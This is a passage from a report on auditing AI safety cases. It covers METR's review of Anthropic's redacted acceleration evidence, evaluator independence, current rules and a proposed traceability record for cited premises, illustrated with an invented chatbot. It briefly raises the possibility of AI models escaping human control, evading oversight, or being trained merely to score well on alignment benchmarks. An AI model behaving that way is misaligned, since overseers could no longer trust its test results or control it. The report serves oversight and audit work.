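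The problem is worst for one of the report's most important claims. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is only as reliable as METR's search, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so an outsider can't tell which ones METR considered or why it dismissed them.

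Even METR was unable to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the planned check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. If a safety case claimed that Anthropic devotes a certain share of its compute to safety, only the company's word would support that claim.

### The same estimate in public and in private

METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as part of the same project, so it could read a private version of the report and compare it with the public one.

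In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, but that the company did not yet believe the speed had doubled. This matches the public version, in which the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

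The public wording, "less than two", was consistent with the central estimate, so it was not false. But nobody can measure research acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic's warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Readers needed to know that Anthropic might already have reached that threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

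An auditor who compared a citation with the public report would have found that they matched exactly, because the important qualification disappeared earlier, when Anthropic turned the private text into the public one. The auditor should therefore treat the public version of a confidential report as a secondary source and ask the developer whether the full version states the premise as strongly.

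### Anthropic's reasons and the evaluators' independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about compute and training, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic described the November redactions as an attempt to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on similar grounds. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it.

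If faster AI progress is dangerous, there is a safety argument for hiding methods that speed it up. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader can't tell which reason led to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". In November, at least, Anthropic let METR publish the unwelcome conclusion that the company might have crossed its own threshold.

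Anthropic has responded to the secrecy by beginning to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has six people, with company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Unlike in METR's October review, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

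Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in testing frontier models and to be independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

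METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its own future access to companies. An evaluator that takes no money can still need the developer's permission to do its job.

Working inside the company may add to the pressure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. But Chiodo also says that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are no more useful than none, and working inside the company is probably the easiest way to get that access. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. These rules would help with job offers and money, but auditors would still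 depend on developers for access unless a law or a binding agreement obliged developers to admit evaluators.

### Testing the remedies

**Redaction statements.** METR negotiates the right to say whether a company redacted anything and whether its findings depend on the redacted material. Such a statement is most useful when the findings don't depend on that material. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, so a reader can check most of the reasoning. In November the findings did depend on redacted material, and the statement served only as a warning. METR also could not always say much about the missing evidence, because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

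For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. In a summary reproduced on backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR explained that the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control. This protects the evaluator's conclusions, but the published evidence can still be unbalanced. Suppose an evaluator has six reassuring findings about Larch and four worrying ones, and the developer releases all six reassuring findings but only one of the worrying ones. Every published finding would be true, but readers would not see the other three worrying ones.

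Published evidence can also be weaker than the evidence withheld. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence for acceleration is stronger than the public evidence. An evaluator should therefore state whether the published evidence points in the same direction as all the evidence, and roughly how strongly.

When an auditor cannot inspect the evidence, a second reviewer with access to it can check the first reviewer's finding. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to see METR's full report and endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A medicines regulator already has this role when it reads a drug master file that the applicant can't. A second reviewer is particularly useful when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company's data would mislead anyone who read them,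 and a 20% chance that a reviewer misjudges sound data. Confidence in one reviewer's finding is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. If a second reviewer agrees, and their misjudgements are independent, it rises to 0.95 × 0.96, or about 91%. More reviewers cannot raise it above 95%, because they all read the same data. Going higher would require new data, for example from testing the models directly.

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels indicate how much an auditor took on trust. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they must have more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

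METR's November work is hard to assign to a single level of assurance. METR's access to data and staff went well beyond the first level, but it could not try the unreleased models, and Anthropic withdrew one of the planned checks. A single grade would hide these differences, so an auditor should record the level of assurance for each premise as well as for the whole audit. A high level means that the auditor saw a lot of evidence, but the auditor may still have interpreted it incorrectly.

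A developer can record a cryptographic hash of the model file that an evaluator tested, and the evaluator can preserve the questions, settings, software and grading rules. Another reviewer with access can then confirm that the file has the same hash, run the test again and compare the results, allowing for random variation. The model never has to leave the company. Rerunning tests this way would be a good check on benchmark scores for unreleased models, such as the scores METR took from Anthropic.

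Rerunning tests would not have helped with most of what Anthropic redacted, since nobody can rerun an interview or a judgement about bottlenecks. A rerun also repeats any flaw in the test's design. It requires the developer to keep the old model and let someone use it, so the right to a rerun should be in the contract before the first test begins.

### Should the evidence be public?

All of these remedies assume that much of the evidence will stay closed. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is the wrong starting point. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, about six weeks before the November assessment appeared.

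Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies. An auditor compares a claim with a standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those benchmarks. Their public claims are also too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

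Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who don't stand to gain from faster development as employees do, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to pick a friendly one. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would not have to accept its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

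Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and most readers lack the expertise to interpret them. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. An AI auditor could likewise publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

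The comparison with financial audit is weaker than it looks. An investor can use a short audit opinion because accounting rules already define what the auditor is confirming. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare companies with their own policies, regulations and best practice, but also want auditors to be able to define the criteria themselves. Where no agreed criteria exist, the verdict is mostly the auditor's opinion, and a reader who can't see the evidence has no way to assess it. Cotra has the better argument on this point, at least until AI risk has standards that outsiders accept.

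The case for confidential audit is stronger where publication would itself do harm. Cotra mainly wants other companies to be able to copy methods of alignment training and monitoring, while Anthropic says it redacted information that would help competitors build more capable AI. A company could often publish its safety methods and withhold the information about capabilities, and an auditor should object if it uses the latter as a reason to withhold both. The speed of AI research is unusually difficult to report on because the best evidence about it may also show competitors how to go faster. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible and cites METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, for which METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

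### Citing a report whose evidence is closed

In November, Cotra had to rely on closed evidence herself when she used METR's assessment to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers. She told readers that she had not seen the unredacted version and that the redactions included METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. A safety case should be at least as open about evidence its authors have not seen.

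Her calculation also shows how uncertainty in a closed finding can grow. She reasoned that doubling the pace of overall progress without extra training compute would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. She then raised the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. If the algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast, the square would be 2.25. A later author who quoted "ten times" without the steps would present a rough extrapolation from redacted evidence as a measurement.

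News reports shorten the finding too. The summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) has Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". It mentions neither the range nor the restriction to well-specified tasks. A safety case should cite METR directly and include both, for example:

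*METR, which saw non-public data supplied by Anthropic, judged in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Rates of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.*

The weight of such a premise depends on who saw the evidence:

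| Who saw the evidence | How to cite the premise | What weight it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A named evaluator, in full | As the evaluator's judgement, with its range and a list of what is closed | It can support a conclusion, but a load-bearing premise also needs open evidence or a second reviewer |
| An evaluator, in summary only | As the developer's claim, with the checks the evaluator made | Slightly more than the developer's own word |
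| Nobody outside the company | As the developer's statement | An assumption, so the auditor should report whether the conclusion survives without it |

Cotra's estimate and the AI Futures Project's revised forecast both rely heavily on METR's assessment. A safety case that cites all three therefore has one main source for the acceleration, and the public can't inspect most of METR's assessment.

Whether the premise supports more testing or less also matters. Suppose Larch's developer reads METR's report, worries that progress in its own models may speed up in the same way, and halves its assumed doubling time from four months to two. If better tools could already raise Larch to tasks that take an expert five hours, it would reach the eight-hour danger level in 2 × log₂(8 ÷ 5), or about 1.4 months, so the planned two months between full assessments would be too long. If METR is wrong, or its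 finding doesn't apply to Larch, the developer has run some unnecessary tests. A developer who cited a closed report to justify testing less often would be taking a much larger risk, and the auditor should ask for evidence that someone else can inspect.

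## A standard for tracing cited premises

Current AI rules require developers to produce evidence of safety, and some provide for outside review, but they contain little about the research that developers cite. A developer could follow all of them and still base its safety conclusion on a benchmark paper that nobody had read closely.

### What current rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules, in a code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign the code as a way to comply with the EU AI Act. A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security sends the Commission a model report when it releases one of the most capable models. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that explanation.

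Signatories also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless they search for qualified evaluators and find none, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk they have already found acceptable. To use the second exception, the developer compares the two models' scores on quick benchmarks and confirms that it knows of no difference likely to raise the risk. This comparison is sound only if the benchmarks would reveal a dangerous difference, a premise that often rests on cited work. The code sets standards for the developer's own tests but doesn't require anyone to trace that premise to its source.

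California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to choose their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. They add that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

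SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception would probably cover a developer that honestly misread a benchmark paper, so the law gives developers little reason to look for quotation errors.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit both the EU code and SB 53. The framework covers models OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. A cited premise that justifies other internal use could therefore fall outside the framework.

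On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A commitment to hire auditors doesn't guarantee that they will read the sources behind a safety case, and no agreed standard requires them to.

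The accord also doesn't settle how much outside assessors will see. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them and presented this as meeting its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that plausible but notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier promised evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise.

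OpenAI's guidelines for its own training runs deal more directly with the argument. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A Chinese news article, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives more of the procedure:

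1. The training team writes the safety case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Auditors get enough access to verify what the safety case contains.
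5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

Whoever writes the dissent report would be well placed to trace citations, but tracing isn't among the tasks that 卜 lists. The triggers for a pause also come mostly from OpenAI's own systems. A retracted paper could invalidate a safety case just as a security flaw could, but it wouldn't set off an alert inside the company.

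The UK has no legislation on frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of safety evidence before release. The MPs on the committee note that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company assessments of safety differ. None of the gaps is specifically about cited research. A new verifier with legal powers would still have to decide which sources to open and how far to follow them.

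### Existing ways to grade claims and evidence

Goal Structuring Notation shows how an argument fits together but offers limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough (*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2025). Engineers who work on driverless cars have done the most to develop such guidance.

*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) assesses the support for each claim in two ways. A claim has procedural support if the company has formally specified a process, and implementation support if the company can show it applied that process. Suppose a company claims that it investigates every case of sudden braking. A written procedure that names the investigators and sets a deadline would give the claim procedural support. Completed investigation files would give it implementation support.

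Schnelle and colleagues also assess the status of each piece of evidence separately from the claims, so a document in good order can't raise a claim's score by itself. They provide detailed scoring tables but intend the results mainly to help a company decide what to improve. They say the method is a starting point for judging the credibility of a whole safety case and is not conclusive on its own.

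Both kinds of support suit work that a company does itself. A cited benchmark paper wasn't produced under the developer's procedures, and a careful procedure for choosing citations doesn't make an old result apply to a new model. A standard for cited premises can keep the separate judgements, but it also needs a judgement about whether the cited result applies to the new model.

Outsiders have begun to assess driverless-car safety cases too. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited how Waymo manages its safety case programme, from creating claims to identifying evidence. Such an audit can show that Waymo has a sound process, but not that any particular claim is true. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, compares a developer's argument with safety cases that others have already reviewed, and then grades the evidence. Wagner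 has used the method on several developers. Starting from a reviewed argument saves work, but a threat missing from that argument could go unnoticed at every company assessed this way.

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes scoring public documents about AI models from 0 to 4 in eight categories, such as the threat model, the evidence about capabilities, and safeguards. The category weights add up to 100. Samadi separates the quality of the documentation from confidence in the evidence, because a well-organised document may rely on tests that outsiders can't see. Unreported evidence gets little or no credit, but redacted evidence can get some if the company explains what it withheld and why.

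The weights are deliberately approximate, and a document can score well despite a fatal gap. Evidence about capabilities has a weight of 14, so a document with no such evidence and full marks for everything else would score 86 out of 100. If its safety case were an inability argument, that argument would have no support.

Samadi's own preparation shows why versions matter. A research dossier compiled for the framework gave the wrong date for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and used version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework when version 3.1 was current. Samadi found both mistakes by opening the original documents.

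### The traceability record

The standard proposed here is this reference's own combination of these methods and the practices from earlier sections. No regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it in an audit. Its basic unit is a ten-field record, one for each cited premise.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | The premise word for word, and what would happen to the conclusion if it were false |
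| Passage relied on | The sentence, table or figure in the cited document, with its qualifications |
| Root source | The document with the original data or reasoning, and every document in between |
| Version and date | The edition the developer used, and any later correction or retraction |
| Warrant for transfer | Why a result from the tested setting should hold for this system and this use |
| Shared dependencies | Data, authors, funding or test designs in common with the premise's other sources |
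| Access | Who has seen the underlying evidence, and what remains closed |
| Contrary evidence | Where the checker searched, what turned up and how the developer answered |
| Validity period | The expiry date, and any event that would end the period sooner |
| Checker and verdict | Names, date, verdict and reasons |

The developer should complete the first nine fields when it adds the premise to the safety case, while its staff still remember why they chose the source. A checker who had no part in writing the safety case then verifies these entries and adds one of five verdicts: supported, supported in a narrower form, unsupported, contradicted, or unchecked.

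The version field also helps prevent double counting. For instance, Schnelle and colleagues published their work as a preprint in June 2025 and as a conference paper in April 2026, under the same title. A developer who cited both would appear to have two sources.

The field for contrary evidence needs to include the developer's response because companies often don't publish one. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluators, published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it or without crediting the evaluator. A safety case is a good place to report such a fix, since a reader who knows about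 the finding will otherwise assume it still applies.

If a search for contrary evidence finds nothing, the record should list the databases and search terms used, because that result means little if the search was brief.

### How far to trace a premise

A checker can examine a premise at three depths. A passage check compares the premise with the document the developer cited. A root check follows the citations to the original work, completes all ten fields and searches for contrary evidence. A data check does the same and also examines the original data or test logs, obtained directly from whoever produced them.

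How far an auditor should trace a cited premise depends on how important the premise is to the argument, which the auditor can test by deleting it, and on the worst credible harm if the conclusion is wrong.

| Worst credible harm | Conclusion fails without the premise | Conclusion is weaker without it | Conclusion barely changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited and reversible | Root check | Passage check | Passage check on a random sample |
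| Serious but recoverable | Data check | Root check | Passage check |
| Severe or irreversible | Data check by two people | Root check | Root check |

The auditor, not the developer, should decide which row applies. Premises that share a source count as one premise for this purpose.

Sampling is suitable only for premises that matter little individually. Suppose a safety case has 20 such premises, two of which misquote their sources, and the auditor checks ten at random. The chance of catching at least one of the two is:

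1 − (10 × 9) ÷ (20 × 19) ≈ 76%

Checking a sample of premises is a reasonable test of whether the developer cites carefully, but a poor way to check a premise that could invalidate the conclusion if it is false. If the sample contains a major error, the auditor should check the other ten premises. The developer shouldn't know in advance which premises the auditor will pick.

The checker can stop tracing a premise after reaching the original work and completing the check required by the table. The checker can also stop as soon as the premise fails, since there is no point in requesting the data behind a paper that doesn't support the claim. If the next document is closed, the checker records who has read it and stops there.

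An auditor who runs out of time should treat every unchecked premise as false and see whether the conclusion still holds. If it does, the auditor can give an opinion on it. If it doesn't, the auditor should report that the conclusion depends on unchecked premises and list them.

### When a premise fails

The developer can then narrow the claim to what the source supports, replace the evidence with something better, or withdraw the conclusion.

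Narrowing the premise is usually the quickest option, but the developer also has to narrow every claim that depends on it. If a premise about all cyberattacks becomes a premise about one kind, the conclusion may no longer cover the planned use. If the developer narrows the premise but not the conclusion, the gap between the cited work and the premise becomes a gap between the premise and the conclusion.

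Replacement evidence needs its own record and the same depth of checking. The developer should also explain how it found the new source, because someone who keeps searching for a paper that supports the premise will often find one, even when most of the literature contradicts it.

If neither option works, the developer has to withdraw the conclusion and stop any activity it was supposed to justify. For a model already on sale, this could mean restricting access or turning off a feature until there is a new argument. The failed record stays in the file with its date.

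### A complete record

The chatbot Rowan and all the documents in this example are invented. Rowan's developer plans to release it to the public. The safety case concludes that Rowan needs no special safeguards against biological misuse, because it can't give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon. Rowan scored 48% on a benchmark of questions about ordinary laboratory work, on which biologists averaged 60%. An evaluator's report, which cites the benchmark paper, connects the score to the conclusion.

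| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | "Models that score below the expert average do not give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon." The conclusion fails without it. |
| Passage relied on | The evaluator's report: "Models below the expert average are unlikely to help novices much with complex laboratory work." |
| Root source | The benchmark paper. It reports how well biologists and models answered the questions. The researchers tested no novices and did not study whether a model's score predicts how much it helps anyone. |
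| Version and date | The report, from March 2026, cites the first version of the paper. Its authors later removed 20 faulty questions, which raised the expert average from 57% to 60%. This does not affect the verdict. |
| Warrant for transfer | The developer argues that a model that knows less than an expert cannot help a novice much. But a novice knows far less than either, and may need help with only part of a task. |
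| Shared dependencies | The developer also cites a panel of ten biologists, eight of whom agreed with the premise. Six of those eight wrote questions for the benchmark. The other four panel members were evenly split. |
| Access | Both documents are public. The benchmark's authors keep its questions confidential, and the checkers saw only a small sample. |
| Contrary evidence | In a trial from June 2026, 120 novices attempted a harmless laboratory task. Of the 60 who could use a language model, 21 succeeded, compared with 9 of the 60 who had only web search. The model had scored 45% on the benchmark. The developer had not seen the trial. |
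| Validity period | None, because the premise failed. The developer had proposed twelve months. |
| Checker and verdict | R. Amin and J. Holt, 2 December 2026. Unsupported. Amin first wrote "contradicted", but the two agreed on "unsupported" because the trial's task was harmless and may not represent weapons work. |

The premise changed at each step. The benchmark compared scores, and the evaluator inferred that low-scoring models were unlikely to help novices much. Rowan's developer then replaced "unlikely" with "do not" and changed the subject from laboratory work to weapons. A passage check would have caught the developer's changes, but only a root check could show that no data supported the evaluator's inference.

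The model in the trial scored lower than Rowan, but 35% of novices succeeded with it, compared with 15% without it, a difference of 20 percentage points, give or take 15. A score below the expert average therefore doesn't rule out substantial help with laboratory work.

Rowan's developer could narrow the premise to "Rowan answers fewer laboratory questions correctly than biologists do". The sources support that, but it isn't a reason to release Rowan without safeguards. Replacing the evidence would require a similar trial with Rowan itself, which the developer expects to take three months. It decides to withdraw the conclusion and write a different argument:

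| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Rowan needs no special biological safeguards | Rowan is safe enough to release with a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests |
| Main argument | Rowan lacks the ability to help | The filter stops Rowan from helping |
| Role of the 48% score | Main evidence | Background |
| Decision | Release now | Release once outsiders have tested the filter |

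The check showed that the developer had no good reason to believe Rowan was harmless, but not that Rowan is dangerous. The new argument will also rest on cited premises, such as a published estimate of how often similar filters fail, and each needs a record.

### Cost and delay

The check on Rowan's premise might take 22 hours:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Find the documents and compare their versions | 1 |
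| Compare the wording at each step | 2 |
| Read the benchmark paper and its methods | 3 |
| Assess whether the result transfers to Rowan | 3 |
| Look for links between the panel and the benchmark | 2 |
| Search for contrary evidence | 3 |
| Second checker's separate review | 5 |
| Settle the disagreement, hear the developer's reply and write the record | 3 |

These figures are guesses, and a premise that survived would take longer to trace. Getting and examining the benchmark's data might add 18 hours, for a total of 40.

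Suppose a safety case has 40 cited premises. Five are each necessary for the conclusion, another 15 matter somewhat, and 20 matter little. Assume an ordinary root check takes six hours and a passage check takes one.

| | Limited harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the argument as a graph | 15 hours | 40 hours |
| Five essential premises | 30 hours | 200 hours |
| Fifteen premises that matter somewhat | 15 hours | 90 hours |
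| Twenty minor premises | 10 hours (sample of ten) | 120 hours |
| Total | 70 hours | 450 hours |

That is two weeks' work for one person in the first case and about three months' in the second, compared with roughly four person-months for the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. At an assumed $200 an hour, the audits would cost $14,000 and $90,000. A company that spends many millions of dollars training a model can afford the larger sum. A small company might not, but it would more often qualify for the shorter audit, because the table assigns audits according to the harm a product could do.

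Records can also be reused. If ten developers cite the same benchmark paper, one thorough check of it could serve them all, and each would redo only the fields that depend on its own model and argument. But an error in the shared record would spread to all ten safety cases, so a second person should still read the source when the potential harm is severe.

Language models could do some of the searching. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how they can review assurance cases, including one for Baidu's Apollo driverless cars, using prompts that contain the argument, a criterion for judging it and the reasoning steps to follow. A model given only the argument can find a claim presented without evidence, but it also needs the cited paper to find that a benchmark's authors tested no novices.

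Delay is a stronger objection than cost, since three months is a long time in AI development. But most of the work doesn't have to wait for the finished model. The benchmark paper, the evaluator's report and the June trial all existed before Rowan did, and only the three hours spent on transfer required knowledge of Rowan. A developer could start tracing premises when it plans its tests, and several people can work at once.

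Waiting is sometimes dangerous, for example when an update fixes a security flaw that criminals are already using. The developer should then release the update, mark the untraced premises as unchecked and set a short deadline for checking them. It shouldn't use this exception to add new abilities to the model.

### Box-ticking and false precision

A developer could fill in all ten fields without learning anything. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, warn that showing compliance with a process can't ensure that the evidence is sufficient. A complete set of records is evidence that someone followed a process, but a busy manager may take it as proof that the premises are true.

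The record requires an auditor to give passages and reasons instead of ticking a box marked "source verified". This makes it harder to approve a premise that the source does not support, because the auditor has no supporting sentence to copy out. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for independent safety assessors, says that assessors should justify their own conclusions with argument and evidence. A verdict without reasons should therefore count as unchecked.

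Whoever commissions the audit can also test the checkers by secretly altering five citations before the audit starts and counting how many they find. A checker who notices only half of such errors would have about a 3% chance of finding all five (0.5⁵). Whoever runs the test has to keep a list of the altered citations and correct them afterwards, or the errors could remain in the safety case.

To avoid false precision, the standard gives no overall score, since good records for 39 premises can't make up for the failure of one that the conclusion needs. It states verdicts in words because the evidence rarely justifies a number. The categories still require judgement. One auditor may think a conclusion is "weaker" without a premise while another thinks it "barely changes", and the choice can determine whether anyone reads the root source. When two auditors disagree, they should use the deeper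 check and record why they disagreed.

The hours and boundaries in the tables are first guesses, which a trial could improve. Two teams could apply the standard separately to the same published safety case, then compare which premises they considered essential, what verdicts they reached and how long the work took. If they mostly disagreed about which premises were essential, the definitions would need more work before any regulator made the standard compulsory.
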